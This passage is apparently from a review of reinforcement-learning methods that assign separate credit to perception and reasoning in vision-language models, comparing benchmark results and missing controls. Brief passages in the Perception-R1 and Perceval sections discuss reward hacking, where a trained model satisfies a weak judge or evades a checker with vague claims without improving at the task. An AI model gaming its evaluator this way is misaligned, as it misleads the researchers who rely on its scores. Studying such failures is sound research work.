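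In *Bridging Perception and Reasoning*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested selecting tokens instead of weighting them. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on 2,100 geometry problems, but updated the model using either only the tokens whose log-probability changed most when they removed the image or only those with the highest entropy. They averaged the scores across five benchmarks.

| Share of tokens updated | Most image-dependent | Highest entropy |
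|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50.8% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 54.2% | 55.6% |
| 60% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| 80% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
| All | 57.2% | 57.2% |

Selecting tokens by image dependency was worse than training on all of them in 34 of 35 comparisons on individual benchmarks. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, which also used 2,100 image problems, training on a random 20% of tokens lowered the score by only half a point, while here training on the most image-dependent 20% lowered it by more than six. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that selecting tokens by dependency can be worse than selecting them at random.

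This conflicts with VPPO's results. Huang and colleagues used about 39,000 varied problems, masked half of the image instead of removing it, and used a different formula for the score. The choice of formula mattered a great deal in their own tests. Lu and colleagues conclude that perception and reasoning need to be trained together. Their method updates both kinds of tokens, and they report consistent gains over GRPO and DAPO.

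Some of the results look unstable. Leaving out the least visual 20% of tokens lowered the score on HallusionBench from 69.8% to 53.4%, while leaving out 60% lowered it only to 67.8%.

### Which controls are missing?

| Control | OVC | RVCO | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Shuffled or random weights | yes | no | no |
| Inverted weights | no | no | no |
| Repeated training runs | not reported | not reported | not reported |
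| Extra training time | about 5% | about 4% | about 40% |

If a method ranks words correctly, inverting its weights so that the lowest-ranked words get the most credit should work clearly worse than weighting all words equally.

The extra time matters most for PACE, because its main comparisons all used the same number of training steps, with no additional time for GRPO. Extra training barely improved DAPO in the studies of PGPO and VPPO, but that result may not hold for another model and dataset.

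The error margins in the PACE paper describe how much scores vary when one trained model answers the same questions eight times. Han and colleagues likewise average over several rounds of sampling from one trained model. Neither shows how much scores would vary between training runs. Jin and colleagues' repeated runs differed by up to 0.4 points. In the Geometry3K experiment with and without diagrams, the worst of three normal runs fell 1.5 points below their mean, although this was on a single benchmark of 601 questions. PACE leads VPPO by 0.6 to 1.3 points, which is within the range of these differences.

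### One method in four papers

The papers on OVC, RVCO and PACE all use VPPO as a baseline, so readers can compare the gains that different research groups measured for it over a method with uniform credit.

| Model | Who ran the comparison | Uniform method | VPPO's gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Huang and colleagues | GRPO | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qiu and colleagues | GRPO | 6.8 |
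| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Zhang, Huang and colleagues | GRPO | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qiu and colleagues | GRPO | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Zhang, Huang and colleagues | GRPO | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Han and colleagues | GSPO | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qiu and colleagues | GRPO | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Han and colleagues | GSPO | 0.1 |

VPPO scored higher in every comparison, which is some evidence that it helps. But on Qwen3-VL-4B, one group measured a gain of 6.2 points and the other almost none, although both trained on ViRL39K. The groups used different benchmarks, uniform methods and implementations. Zhang, Huang and colleagues measured about 1,000 seconds per training step for VPPO and 250 to 280 for GRPO, whereas Huang and colleagues had found that VPPO added only about 10% to training time. Each group also compared VPPO with a method of its own.

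Qiu and colleagues compared the most methods on one training setup. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the four methods based on visual dependency scored 64.6% (PAPO), 64.9% (PRPO), 65.2% (PGPO) and 65.7% (VPPO). DAPO scored 61.1%, but MM-Eureka, which changes the data and rewards instead of weighting words by dependency, reached 64.2%. The four visual-dependency scores are too close to rank the methods from a single run of each, and the best is only 1.5 points above MM-Eureka.

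## Can seeing and reasoning be rewarded separately?

In response C of the chart example, the model reads both bars correctly but adds them wrongly. To avoid penalizing the correct reading, a training method has to identify which words report what the image shows and assess whether that report is accurate. Several methods try to do this by marking the perception steps, judging them separately, and using the result to decide how much credit each part of the response gets.

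### Two verdicts on one response

The most complete version is modality-aware credit assignment (MoCA), which Wang and colleagues presented in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* at ICML 2026. They prompt the model to alternate between two kinds of tagged block. The model lists or quotes what it takes from the image in recognition blocks, and plans, calculates and draws conclusions in thinking blocks. It follows this format without training on example responses.

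MoCA then checks the perception with a "blindfolded reasoner", a text-only model with 14 billion parameters that receives the question and all the recognition blocks, but not the image or the thinking blocks. The perception reward $R_P$ is 1 if the reasoner answers correctly and 0 otherwise. MoCA also penalizes recognition text beyond about 800 tokens, to discourage the model being trained from describing everything in the image. Vision-SR1 uses a similar test, but there the model being trained answers from its own description, so weak reasoning can make a good description fail.

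The answer gets its own reward, $R_O$. Many of the training questions have free-form answers, so the same 14-billion-parameter model grades them by following a written step-by-step procedure. On 273 deliberately difficult pairs of answers, its grades matched human labels 91.9% of the time with this procedure, compared with 79.1% when it was only asked whether the two answers meant the same thing.

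The total reward is $R = R_O + 0.3\,R_P$, and the advantage $A$ is this reward minus the average over a group of eight responses. When the answer is wrong, MoCA changes the advantage of the tokens in the recognition blocks to

$$A_{\text{perception}} = \begin{cases} A + 0.2\,|A| & \text{if } R_P = 1,\\ A - 0.2\,|A| & \text{if } R_P = 0.\end{cases}$$

The thinking blocks keep $A$, and so does every token of a response with a right answer.

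### MoCA on the chart question

If the blindfolded reasoner always adds correctly, the four responses fare as follows.

| Response | $R_O$ | $R_P$ | Total reward | Advantage of reasoning | Advantage of perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: read and added correctly | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| B: misread, added correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.78 |
| C: read correctly, added wrongly | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | −0.28 |
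| D: misread, lucky slip | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.35 | +0.35 |

With the answer reward alone, the advantages of each reading would sum to zero, as they do in GRPO. Under MoCA, the advantages of the correct reading sum to +0.37 and those of the misreading to −0.43. Most of this difference comes from the perception bonus, which would produce sums of +0.30 and −0.30 without any special treatment of failed responses.

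The misreading in D, the lucky response, gets no bonus, but training still reinforces it because the larger penalty applies only when the answer is wrong. The correct reading in C still gets a negative advantage. In this group, both advantages would reach zero only if the perception reward counted as much as the answer reward.

The bonus also affects the reasoning because it is part of the reward for the whole response. In B, the correct addition of 20 and 45 gets −0.65, a larger penalty than the answer reward alone would give, while the addition error in C gets a smaller one. MoCA has no rule to protect good reasoning after a misreading.

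The bonus gives the model a training signal on very hard questions. If all eight responses are wrong but one contains sufficient perception, the model learns nothing from GRPO with an answer reward. MoCA gives that response +0.26 and its recognition blocks +0.32, although the faulty reasoning also receives +0.26.

### Can the blindfolded reasoner be trusted?

To test the checker, Wang and colleagues showed three annotators the question, the correct answer and the recognition text for 979 samples, and asked whether the text was sufficient to deduce the answer. The checker agreed with the majority on 86.3% of the samples. It rejected 90 of the 640 texts that the majority found sufficient (14%) and accepted 44 of the 339 that the majority found insufficient (13%).

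The checker wrongly rejects sufficient texts at almost the same rate as it wrongly accepts insufficient ones. Wang and colleagues describe it as conservative because wrong rejections are twice as common as wrong acceptances, but that is only because there are more sufficient texts than insufficient ones. Rejections are also less reliable than approvals, since 23% of rejections in this sample were mistaken, compared with 7% of approvals.

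MoCA's protection rule covers only perception that the checker has approved. If the checker wrongly rejects the perception in a failed response, that perception gets the larger penalty. The MoCA paper argues that the rule makes the method robust to wrong rejections, but it's hard to see how.

Even with these error rates, the checker provides a lot of information. A sufficient text receives the bonus 86% of the time and an insufficient one 13% of the time, a gap of 73 percentage points. That is larger than the 60-point gap in the answer reward between a correct reading and a misreading in the two-stage model with good reasoning and four answer options.

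The larger problem is that a text can lead to the right answer without describing the image correctly. If the model misreads the bars as 35 and 40, the blindfolded reasoner adds them to 75 and approves the perception. The annotators would probably have approved it too, because they didn't see the image either. The 86.3% therefore measures how well the checker judges whether a text leads to the right answer, not how often the text describes the image correctly.

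Like a description in Vision-SR1, a recognition block can reveal the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which of four company logos is missing from a set of slides, and the model's second recognition block states that AWS is the correct answer. The limit on length doesn't prevent this, since stating a conclusion takes only a few words.

### Does better seeing cost reasoning?

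Wang and colleagues argue that uniform credit causes a "seesaw effect", in which a model gets better at perception but worse at reasoning, or the reverse. When training penalizes a correct reading because of a later mistake, the model may unlearn the reading. They trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL using MoCA with parts of the method removed. Each figure below is an average over three benchmarks.

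| Version | Fine visual detail | Documents | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, normal prompt | 73.8% | 34.0% | 48.0% |
| Untrained, tagged blocks | 71.0% | 31.4% | 45.2% |
| Trained on the answer reward | 77.4% | 42.3% | 53.5% |
| Perception reward added | 80.0% | 43.7% | 53.1% |
| Full MoCA | 82.6% | 45.5% | 53.3% |

The perception reward and the routing of credit each added 2.6 points on fine visual detail and less on documents, while reasoning scores barely changed. This is good evidence that rewarding perception separately can improve it without making other abilities worse. The gain from routing is surprisingly large for a rule that changes the advantage of perception tokens by only a fifth, and only in failed responses, so repeated runs would be useful.

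But the same table is also evidence against the seesaw. Training on the answer reward alone, with uniform credit, improved the model on all nine benchmarks. The evidence for the seesaw comes from models that other groups released. DeepEyes, for example, scores 88.9% on V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, but only 45.2% on MMMU. The untrained model scores 71.4% on V\* and 54.3% on MMMU. VL-Rethinker is better than the untrained model at reasoning and slightly worse on V\*. These models learned from different data, while every version of MoCA learned from a mixture of 44,851 questions that includes science problems, documents and detailed photographs. Narrow training data could explain the seesaw without any fault in how training assigns credit.

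### Sorting the steps automatically

Tagged blocks depend on the model putting the right text under the right tag. *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) leaves the response in its ordinary form and sorts its steps afterwards. It measures how much each step's log-probability falls when a plain white image replaces the real one. It then applies a standard clustering method to these values to divide the steps of all the responses to a question into a visual group and a textual group.

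The step's score comes from the model's own confidence in the known answer $Y$. If $h_{\le k}$ is the response up to step $k$, the gain from that step is

$$g_k = \log\pi_\theta(Y\mid I,q,h_{\le k}) - \log\pi_\theta(Y\mid I,q,h_{<k}).$$

In the chart example, a correct reading should make 75 more likely and a misreading should make it less likely, even in the lucky response. For each step, PDCR adds up the gains from that step onwards, discounting later gains by a factor $\gamma$ per step. It then rescales these totals to run from 0 to 1, separately for the visual and textual groups, and adds the result to the usual advantage from the final answer.

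The discount $\gamma$ determines whether this separates seeing from reasoning. With $\gamma = 1$, the gains add up to the final confidence minus the confidence before the step. The readings in all four responses start from the same confidence, so the credit for each would depend on how its response ended, much as in GRPO. With a small $\gamma$, the credit for a reading depends mainly on its own effect on confidence.

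The separate scales address a different problem, which arises when perception steps have much smaller totals than reasoning steps. Suppose the totals run from 0 to 0.4 for perception steps and from 0 to 2 for reasoning steps. On a shared scale from 0 to 1, the best perception step would score 0.2, so good and bad perception steps would get similar scores. On a separate scale, it would score 1. PDCR therefore compares perception steps only with each other, but this discards any information about whether perception or reasoning mattered more to the answer.

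Yoon and colleagues report that the sorting agrees with labels from a GPT model for 76.2% of steps. That is only 7.6 percentage points more than calling every step reasoning, which would agree for 68.6% of steps because the other 31.4% were perception.

A control with random sorting gives a better idea of what the division is worth. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
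|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.6% | 51.5% |
| Confidence gains on one scale (PACR) | 44.4% | 52.2% |
| Confidence gains, steps sorted at random | 44.1% | 52.3% |
| PDCR | 45.2% | 52.9% |

Sorting steps by dependence on the image scored 1.1 and 0.6 points higher than sorting them at random. The advantage is small but appears at both sizes, and the random version uses the same formula and number of groups, so the choice of steps seems to matter somewhat. Measuring confidence adds about half to the compute GRPO needs for a training step, and the comparison with a white image adds another pass.

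### Different evidence for each role

PDCR uses the same kind of evidence, confidence in the answer, for both groups. In *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a perception step should draw on the image, while a reasoning step should draw on the perception the model has already written. Their method, SRPO, has the model write one perception section, then one reasoning section.

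They first checked this idea on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL without further training. When they masked the image, the log-probability of perception tokens fell by 0.20 to 0.29 nats per token, and that of reasoning tokens by only 0.01 to 0.05. When they kept the image but removed the perception section, the log-probability of reasoning tokens fell by 0.13 to 0.27. So the models relied on their written perception even when the image was still available.

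SRPO turns these comparisons into credit. For a perception token, $\delta$ is the log-probability with the real image minus the log-probability with a masked one. For a reasoning token, it is the log-probability with the perception section minus the log-probability without it. The raw score is

$$r = e^{\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat A)\,\delta}.$$

SRPO compares each score with the response's average, converts it into a positive weight within fixed limits, and multiplies the token's advantage by that weight.

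SRPO differs from VPPO and PGPO, which increase the penalty on visual words in a failed response, because its score depends on whether the image raises or lowers a word's probability. In the earlier example of two digits, the image raises the probability of the correct one from 0.1 to 0.9. In a failed response, the correct digit gets a raw score of 0.11 and the misreading gets 9, so the misreading is penalized more. But if something in the picture misleads the model and makes the wrong digit more likely, the scores swap and SRPO penalizes the misreading less than the correct digit.

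MoCA has no counterpart to SRPO's rule for reasoning. In response B, 65 follows from the misread values 20 and 45, so removing the perception section should make 65 less likely, and SRPO reduces the penalty on it. In D, 75 does not follow from what the model wrote, so it should receive less of the reward. Both changes go in the right direction, but SRPO can't reverse the sign of an advantage, so the misreading in D still gets a positive one.

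Jiang and colleagues trained on ViRL39K and averaged nine benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.0% | 50.8% |
| DAPO | 43.8% | 52.3% |
| SRPO | 48.1% | 55.0% |
| SRPO, image masking as evidence for both roles | 47.3% | 53.5% |
| SRPO without the uncertainty penalty | 44.1% | 50.7% |

SRPO has a large lead over GRPO and DAPO, but much of it depends on an extra penalty for writing tokens the model is unsure of. At 7 billion parameters, SRPO without this penalty scores about the same as GRPO and below DAPO. The baselines kept their own optimization settings, so they probably trained without the penalty. A GRPO run with the same penalty would show how much of the lead comes from assigning credit by role. The benefit of using different evidence for the two roles is easier to isolate, with gains of 0.8 and 1.4 points.

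Jiang and colleagues also had two commercial models check what the 7-billion-parameter versions wrote about the images, using 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. SRPO's responses covered 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points more of the relevant visual facts than DAPO's, and the share with a confirmed visual error was 3 to 14 points lower. They note that this doesn't establish that better perception caused the higher scores.

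### Checking what the model says it sees

Unlike these signals, the visual perception reward from Xiao and colleagues directly tests a model's reading against what is in the picture, using a list of facts for each problem. To build the lists, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the training problems from Geometry3K, and a text model extracted visual facts, such as the length of a side, from the correct solutions. This left 1,442 of the 2,101 problems. A manual check found that 96% of the extracted facts were accurate. During training, a judge model compares each response with the list, and the reward is the share of facts that the response states correctly.

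This catches the misreading of 30 and 45 as 35 and 40, which the reasoner that cannot see the image would accept. It can also penalize a valid solution that relies on facts that are not among Gemini's. The reward goes to the whole response, so it changes what training rewards but not how training divides credit within the response.

The trained model, Perception-R1, averaged 53.0% over eight benchmarks, compared with 51.7% for a version without the visual reward and 50.6% for plain GRPO. The version without the visual reward scored higher than plain GRPO because it included a penalty on repetition, which Xiao and colleagues added because the visual reward made responses more repetitive. On their 50 MathVista problems, the trained model's reading of the image improved on ten and worsened on two ($p=0.04$). After training on answers alone, it improved on four and worsened on two.

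Results depend heavily on the quality of the judge. When a 7-billion-parameter model replaced the larger judge, the visual reward rose quickly and levelled off early, while accuracy fell below that of the untrained model on MathVerse (46.1% against 47.4%) and MathVision (24.2% against 25.1%). Xiao and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the judge without getting better at the task. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when a loosely instructed language model marked the final answers.

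A process reward model avoids the need for a list of facts. It is a separate model that judges the steps of a response, and Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained one for perception, called Perceval. It sees the image, checks each claim in the response against it, and returns the exact words of any false claim. They trained it on annotations by Gemini 2.5 Pro. With $m_t = 1$ for a word that Perceval flags and 0 for any other, the advantage becomes

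$$A'_t = \hat A - 0.1\,m_t\,|\hat A|.$$

Unlike MoCA's adjustment, Perceval's penalty also applies when the answer is right. The misreading in D gets +0.9 instead of +1, and the one in B gets −1.1. The correct reading in C stays at −1 because Perceval only adds penalties.

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored 83.3% on V\* after training with Perceval, compared with 80.1% under GRPO. V\* has only 191 questions, so this is a difference of six right answers. Scores on several mathematics and chart benchmarks also rose, although Min and colleagues applied the penalty only to perception data.

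Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the score on V\* to 78.5%, below GRPO's. Min and colleagues suggest that the flagged phrases also contain harmless words, such as articles and prepositions, which are then penalised too. If they are right, it may be better to flag only the false number or object, but they don't report testing this.

They checked for reward hacking by tracking the share of responses that Perceval flagged. The share fell at first and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that the model had not learned to deceive the checker. This is weak evidence, because the share is based on Perceval's verdicts and so can't reveal errors that Perceval misses. A model could also lower the share by making vaguer claims.

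Using the flags after training gives better evidence that they are informative. Min and colleagues cut off a response at its first flagged claim and let the model continue from there, up to four times. This reached 88.0% accuracy on V\*, compared with 85.3% for taking the most common of four answers.

### Teachers that correct perception

A larger model can provide a correction for every token rather than a single judgment. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, the larger "teacher" model computes the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. *Correcting What You Cannot See* (Xiong, Xue and Lin, 2026) uses distillation for the perception section and reinforcement learning for the reasoning. Its method, perception-correction distillation (PCD), identifies which readings most need correcting.

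For each question, the student writes two perception sections and continues each one four times. The share of right answers among the four continuations is the perception success rate (PSR). Xiong and colleagues prove that this rate alone can't identify a bad perception section. If $q$ is the chance that the perception is sufficient and $\rho$ is the chance of success when it is, the expected rate is $\rho q$ when lucky answers are rare. As in the two-stage model, a low rate can come from a low $q$ or a low $\rho$.

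The proof treats each perception section separately, but two sections for the same question share the same $\rho$. Given enough continuations, comparing their success rates can therefore show which section is better, though not whether both are bad.

PCD adds the teacher's disagreement as a second source of evidence:

$$d = (1-\text{PSR})\times\widetilde{\text{KL}},$$

where $\widetilde{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence between student and teacher on the perception section, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reading receives extra correction only if its continuations fail and the teacher disagrees with it. This would leave the reading in response C mostly alone, provided the teacher reads the bars correctly too. If the teacher makes the same mistake as the student, PCD can't detect it. *Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit for its own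 method, which can transfer a teacher's visual grounding but can't repair the teacher's blindness.

On six benchmarks outside the training data, a 2-billion-parameter student scored 49.3% with PCD, 47.1% when every reading received equal correction, and 48.7% with reinforcement learning alone. Choosing which readings to correct therefore mattered, but the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was only 0.6 points. (Seven of PCD's scores in the main results are identical to those of a different variant in this comparison, so at least one of the two tables probably contains an error.) For an 8-billion-parameter student, PCD averaged 61.2% over eight benchmarks and uniform distillation averaged 56.9%. No run at that size used reinforcement learning alone, so the gain could come largely from training the reasoning.

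Some teachers are copies of the student that are also given the correct answer. This avoids needing a larger model but creates a new shortcut. If the answer to a chart question is 75, the teacher can favour words that lead to 75 without using the chart, and the student learns to imitate them. To prevent this, *Seeing Before Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called ViGOS, in which an image-only teacher guides the student's description and a teacher given the answer guides the reasoning after it. *ViCuR* (2026) gives the teacher relevant visual evidence instead of the answer.

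On eight general benchmarks, ViGOS and ordinary self-distillation scored almost the same, averaging 41.4% and 41.1% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 51.0% and 51.1% with a 7-billion-parameter one. ViGOS led by about three points with the smaller model and nearly five with the larger one on ViLP, where the image contradicts common knowledge or a statement in the question. In one example, a picture shows the Statue of Liberty with the Eiffel Tower behind it. The model trained with ordinary self-distillation mentions the Eiffel Tower but still answers New York, while the ViGOS model answers Paris. These results are consistent with the split preventing a shortcut that most benchmarks don't penalize.

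### Where does seeing end?

Every method here assumes that we can distinguish perception from reasoning, at least roughly, but many statements about images involve both. "The slope is positive" reports what a graph shows, but it also compares the heights of two points. Wang and colleagues use this example in replying to the objection that some visual patterns, such as mazes, are hard to describe in words. They argue that explicit reasoning needs discrete facts as premises, so the model has to extract them from the image anyway. This is plausible for charts and documents, but for a maze, finding the facts worth stating may be most of the problem.

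Reasoning also directs perception, so a model that misunderstands the question may accurately read the wrong bar. The blindfolded reasoner would reject the result as insufficient, and MoCA would penalize the recognition block, even though the model's mistake was choosing the wrong place to look. MoCA at least lets the model think first and look again later. SRPO, PCD and ViGOS require perception before reasoning, so the model has to anticipate everything it will need, and a second look counts as reasoning.

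Measurements suggest that there is a real but imprecise division between seeing and reasoning. In SRPO's diagnostic test, masking the image affected perception tokens far more than reasoning tokens. But the effect on reasoning tokens was more than four times as large on LogicVista, a benchmark of visual logic puzzles, as on MathVerse, so the division seems less clear when the image is harder to put into words.

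Enforcing the division can also lower a model's scores. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model to use tagged blocks, its average fell by nearly three points in all three groups of benchmarks. Training more than made up for this, but they don't report a model trained on the same questions without the tags, so it's unclear whether the format still lowers its scores after training.

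## What if the response branches, or contains generated images?

A training method can also credit a perception step without a separate judge. It keeps the step, has the model finish the response from there several times, and counts the right answers. Xiong and colleagues used such a count to find readings that needed correcting, and tree-based methods turn it into an advantage.

In response C of the chart example, the model could keep its correct reading of the bars and rewrite the rest. Using the made-up success rates from earlier, it would reach 75 about 90% of the time, compared with 10% after the misreading. Comparing the two rates gives the correct reading positive credit even though C failed, and the misreading negative credit even though D succeeded.

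The misreading of 35 and 40 would still get positive credit, no matter how many times the model continued from it. The model also still has the chart as input while it continues, so a misreading that it usually corrects gets little blame.

### What extra continuations add

With a limited sampling budget, one can sample either more independent responses or more continuations from each of a few openings. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare the two in *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*. They consider $K$ openings with $M$ continuations each. An opening's value is the average reward of its $M$ continuations, and its advantage comes from comparing that value with the other openings' values, as in GRPO.

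As $K$ grows, the variance of an opening's advantage approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{M\,\sigma_\pi^2},$$

where $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance of the reward among continuations of that opening, and $\sigma_\pi^2$ is the variance of the true success rates among openings. More openings therefore can't remove the noise from what happens after each one, but more continuations can.

The formula is an approximation for large $M$, and it can be far off for GRPO, where $M=1$. If the correct reading succeeds 60% of the time and the misreading 40%, it gives a variance of 24, although GRPO's advantages here would be close to ±1 and so have a variance of at most about 1. A direct calculation for large groups shows the benefit more clearly:

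| Success after correct reading / misreading | Continuations | Average advantage of correct reading | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 1 | +0.80 | 0.60 |
| 90% / 10% | 4 | +0.94 | 0.35 |
| 60% / 40% | 1 | +0.20 | 0.98 |
| 60% / 40% | 4 | +0.38 | 0.93 |

In both cases, four continuations double the signal-to-noise ratio. Giving visual words a larger weight doesn't change it, so branching provides information that reweighting can't.

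Wang and colleagues conclude that branching may be necessary for accurate advantages without a critic. That is true of the advantage of a single opening, but training averages its updates over many responses, so sampling more responses also reduces the noise in the overall update, even if each advantage stays noisy.

Their experiments with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL fit this more modest view. Their method, GRPO-MA, samples several answers after each completed "thought".

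| Task | 4 responses | 16 responses | 4 thoughts, 4 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 65.1% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| Pointing to the usable part of an object | 78.9% | 89.3% | 90.0% |
| Questions about infographics | 73.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |

Branching did about as well as 16 independent responses, but each training step took 58% to 65% as long because an answer is much shorter than a thought. Its advantage was clearer in predicting paths of motion, where the average distance from the correct path was 151, compared with 165 for 16 independent responses.

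GRPO-MA doesn't separate seeing from reasoning. On the visual tasks, it branches after the whole thought, so a misreading and the conclusions drawn from it get the same advantage. If the model has already written "20 plus 45 is 65" in its thought, all four sampled answers will usually be 65.

### MBPO: branching inside the reasoning

Multi-branch policy optimization (MBPO), from Lyu and colleagues, branches earlier. The model writes several openings of up to 100 tokens, then several continuations of each, and completes the responses at the last level. A segment ends early if the model writes a marker showing that it is looking at the image again. With four branches at each of three levels, one question can produce 64 complete responses.

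MBPO scores the complete responses, then works backwards, setting each segment's value to the average value of the segments that continue it. To get a segment's advantage, it takes the segment's value, subtracts the average value of its siblings (the segments that continue from the same point), and divides the result by the standard deviation of the siblings' values.

Suppose a tree for the chart question has two openings, one for each reading, and four continuations of each. Three continuations of the correct reading reach 75, and so does one continuation of the misreading.

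| Step | Value | Average among siblings | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 0.75 | 0.50 | +1.00 |
| Misreading | 0.25 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Right addition after correct reading | 1 | 0.75 | +0.58 |
| Addition error after correct reading | 0 | 0.75 | −1.73 |
| Right addition after misreading | 0 | 0.25 | −0.58 |
| Lucky slip after misreading | 1 | 0.25 | +1.73 |

Response C now gets a reward for the reading and a penalty for the addition, as it should. But the lucky slip in D gets the largest advantage in the tree, and even accurate credit assignment would reward it.

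Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how much a step mattered. Two openings with values of 0.52 and 0.48 would also get +1 and −1. With only a few continuations, many differences are due to chance. If two openings both succeed half the time and the model continues each four times, their measured values differ in 73% of cases, and one gets +1 and the other −1 even though they are equally good.

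Lyu and colleagues report that the share of non-zero advantages stays high under MBPO but declines under GRPO, and they take this as a sign that MBPO gives a better learning signal. But chance differences also produce non-zero advantages, so accuracy is better evidence. They trained on Geometry3K and also tested on other benchmarks.

| Training | Geometry3K, 3B | Geometry3K, 7B | ChartQA, 3B | ChartQA, 7B |
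|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 42.1% | 74.5% | 78.1% |
| GRPO | 42.6% | 51.3% | 80.2% | 80.0% |
| DAPO | 45.1% | 53.3% | 79.7% | 81.3% |
| GSPO | 44.5% | 52.7% | 79.4% | 79.7% |
| MBPO | 49.9% | 56.1% | 83.5% | 85.2% |

MBPO beats the best competing method by 4.8 and 2.8 points on Geometry3K and by 3.3 and 3.8 points on the chart questions. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the MMK12 dataset instead, MBPO and DAPO both scored 67.7% on the MMK12 test set, although MBPO was again ahead on the chart questions.

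Extra compute doesn't seem to explain the gain. One pass through the data took 19.5 GPU-hours with MBPO and 19.3 with GRPO, and MBPO scored 2.0 to 8.7 points higher in all 11 comparisons at equal compute. (Lyu and colleagues still list high training costs among the method's limitations.) MBPO also reuses segments from earlier updates, which could explain some of the gain. None of the reported ablations removes this reuse or adds it to GRPO.

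In ablations of where to branch, the small model scored 48.4% on Geometry3K with a branch every 100 tokens, 45.2% with branches only at the looking marker, and 49.9% with both. GRPO scored 42.6%, so most of the gain came from branching at fixed intervals, regardless of content.

The marker-only version probably branched very little, because its segments averaged 287 tokens while complete responses from the trained MBPO model averaged 239. Its result therefore doesn't show that looking again is a bad place to branch. A fairer test would place the same number of branches right after perception steps or at random points.

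### When each part of an answer has its own check

Some tasks need no extra continuations, because a program can check parts of the response directly. For example, a model might answer four questions about a set of charts in one response. GRPO would average the four results and give every token the same advantage. *SD-GRPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each answer only with the other responses' answers to the same question, and applies the resulting advantage only to that answer's tokens.

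The average reward tracks the reward for each part less closely as the number of parts grows. If the rewards for the parts are independent and have equal variance, the correlation between the average and any one of them is $1/\sqrt{S}$ for $S$ parts, which is 0.5 for four parts and 0.38 for seven.

Kim and colleagues first had Qwen3-VL describe several unrelated photographs shown side by side, and scored each description by its similarity to a reference. Their method scored 1.2 to 1.5 points higher than GRPO with three or five photographs, and 2.5 to 2.8 points higher with seven. They then tested responses that answered four questions about charts, with and without brief reasoning before each answer. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

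| Model | GRPO, direct | SD-GRPO, direct | GRPO, reasoning | SD-GRPO, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 29.5% | 29.1% | 30.6% | 31.6% |
| 4B | 33.3% | 34.1% | 35.3% | 37.6% |
| 8B | 39.1% | 37.6% | 39.1% | 41.3% |

SD-GRPO helped at all three sizes when the model reasoned before answering, and had no consistent effect when it answered directly. The test set has only 272 questions, so a one-point gain is about three more correct answers.

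Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to misplaced credit, which they prove adds up over longer segments. Their proof is correct, but properly placed credit adds up over the same tokens. The ratio between the two therefore doesn't depend on length, so something else must explain why reasoning helps.

Crediting each part separately can also lose useful information when the parts depend on each other. An equal blend of the separate advantages and the whole-response advantage worked best for captioning scientific figures with several panels. With GPT-4o as the judge, the blend beat SD-GRPO alone by 11 and 18 percentage points at the two model sizes.

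SD-GRPO needs a reference answer for every part. In the chart example, it could separate the reading from the addition if the task also asked for each bar's height. But in these experiments, the reasoning before an answer shares that answer's advantage, so the method still can't distinguish a misread value from a calculation error in the same segment.

### When the model draws the image

So far, the image has been part of the input, so training could assign credit only to the text. Unified models can also generate images, for example by drawing arrows on a map or highlighting part of a photograph before continuing in words. These images are part of the model's output, so training has to assign credit to them too.

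Kim, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reinforcement for Visual-Textual Thinking with Discrete Diffusion Model*, study credit assignment in models that start with masked tokens and fill them in over several rounds, rather than writing from left to right. The model first edits the picture, then reasons in text. A visual reward measures how closely the edited picture resembles a reference, and a text reward is based on the answer and its format.

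With joint credit, the image and text tokens share the sum of these rewards. With factorized credit, the image tokens get only the visual reward and the text tokens get only the text reward. The researchers compared the two methods in two 8-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | LaViDa-O, joint | LaViDa-O, factorized | MMaDA-Parallel, joint | MMaDA-Parallel, factorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 18.8% | 19.7% | 10.1% | 12.8% |
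| MMMU | 42.6% | 43.8% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| V\* | 33.8% | 37.2% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| ChartQA | 62.4% | 66.2% | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| BLINK Jigsaw | 45.3% | 43.5% | 47.7% | 52.0% |
| CV-Bench | 44.1% | 64.3% | 35.1% | 36.5% |
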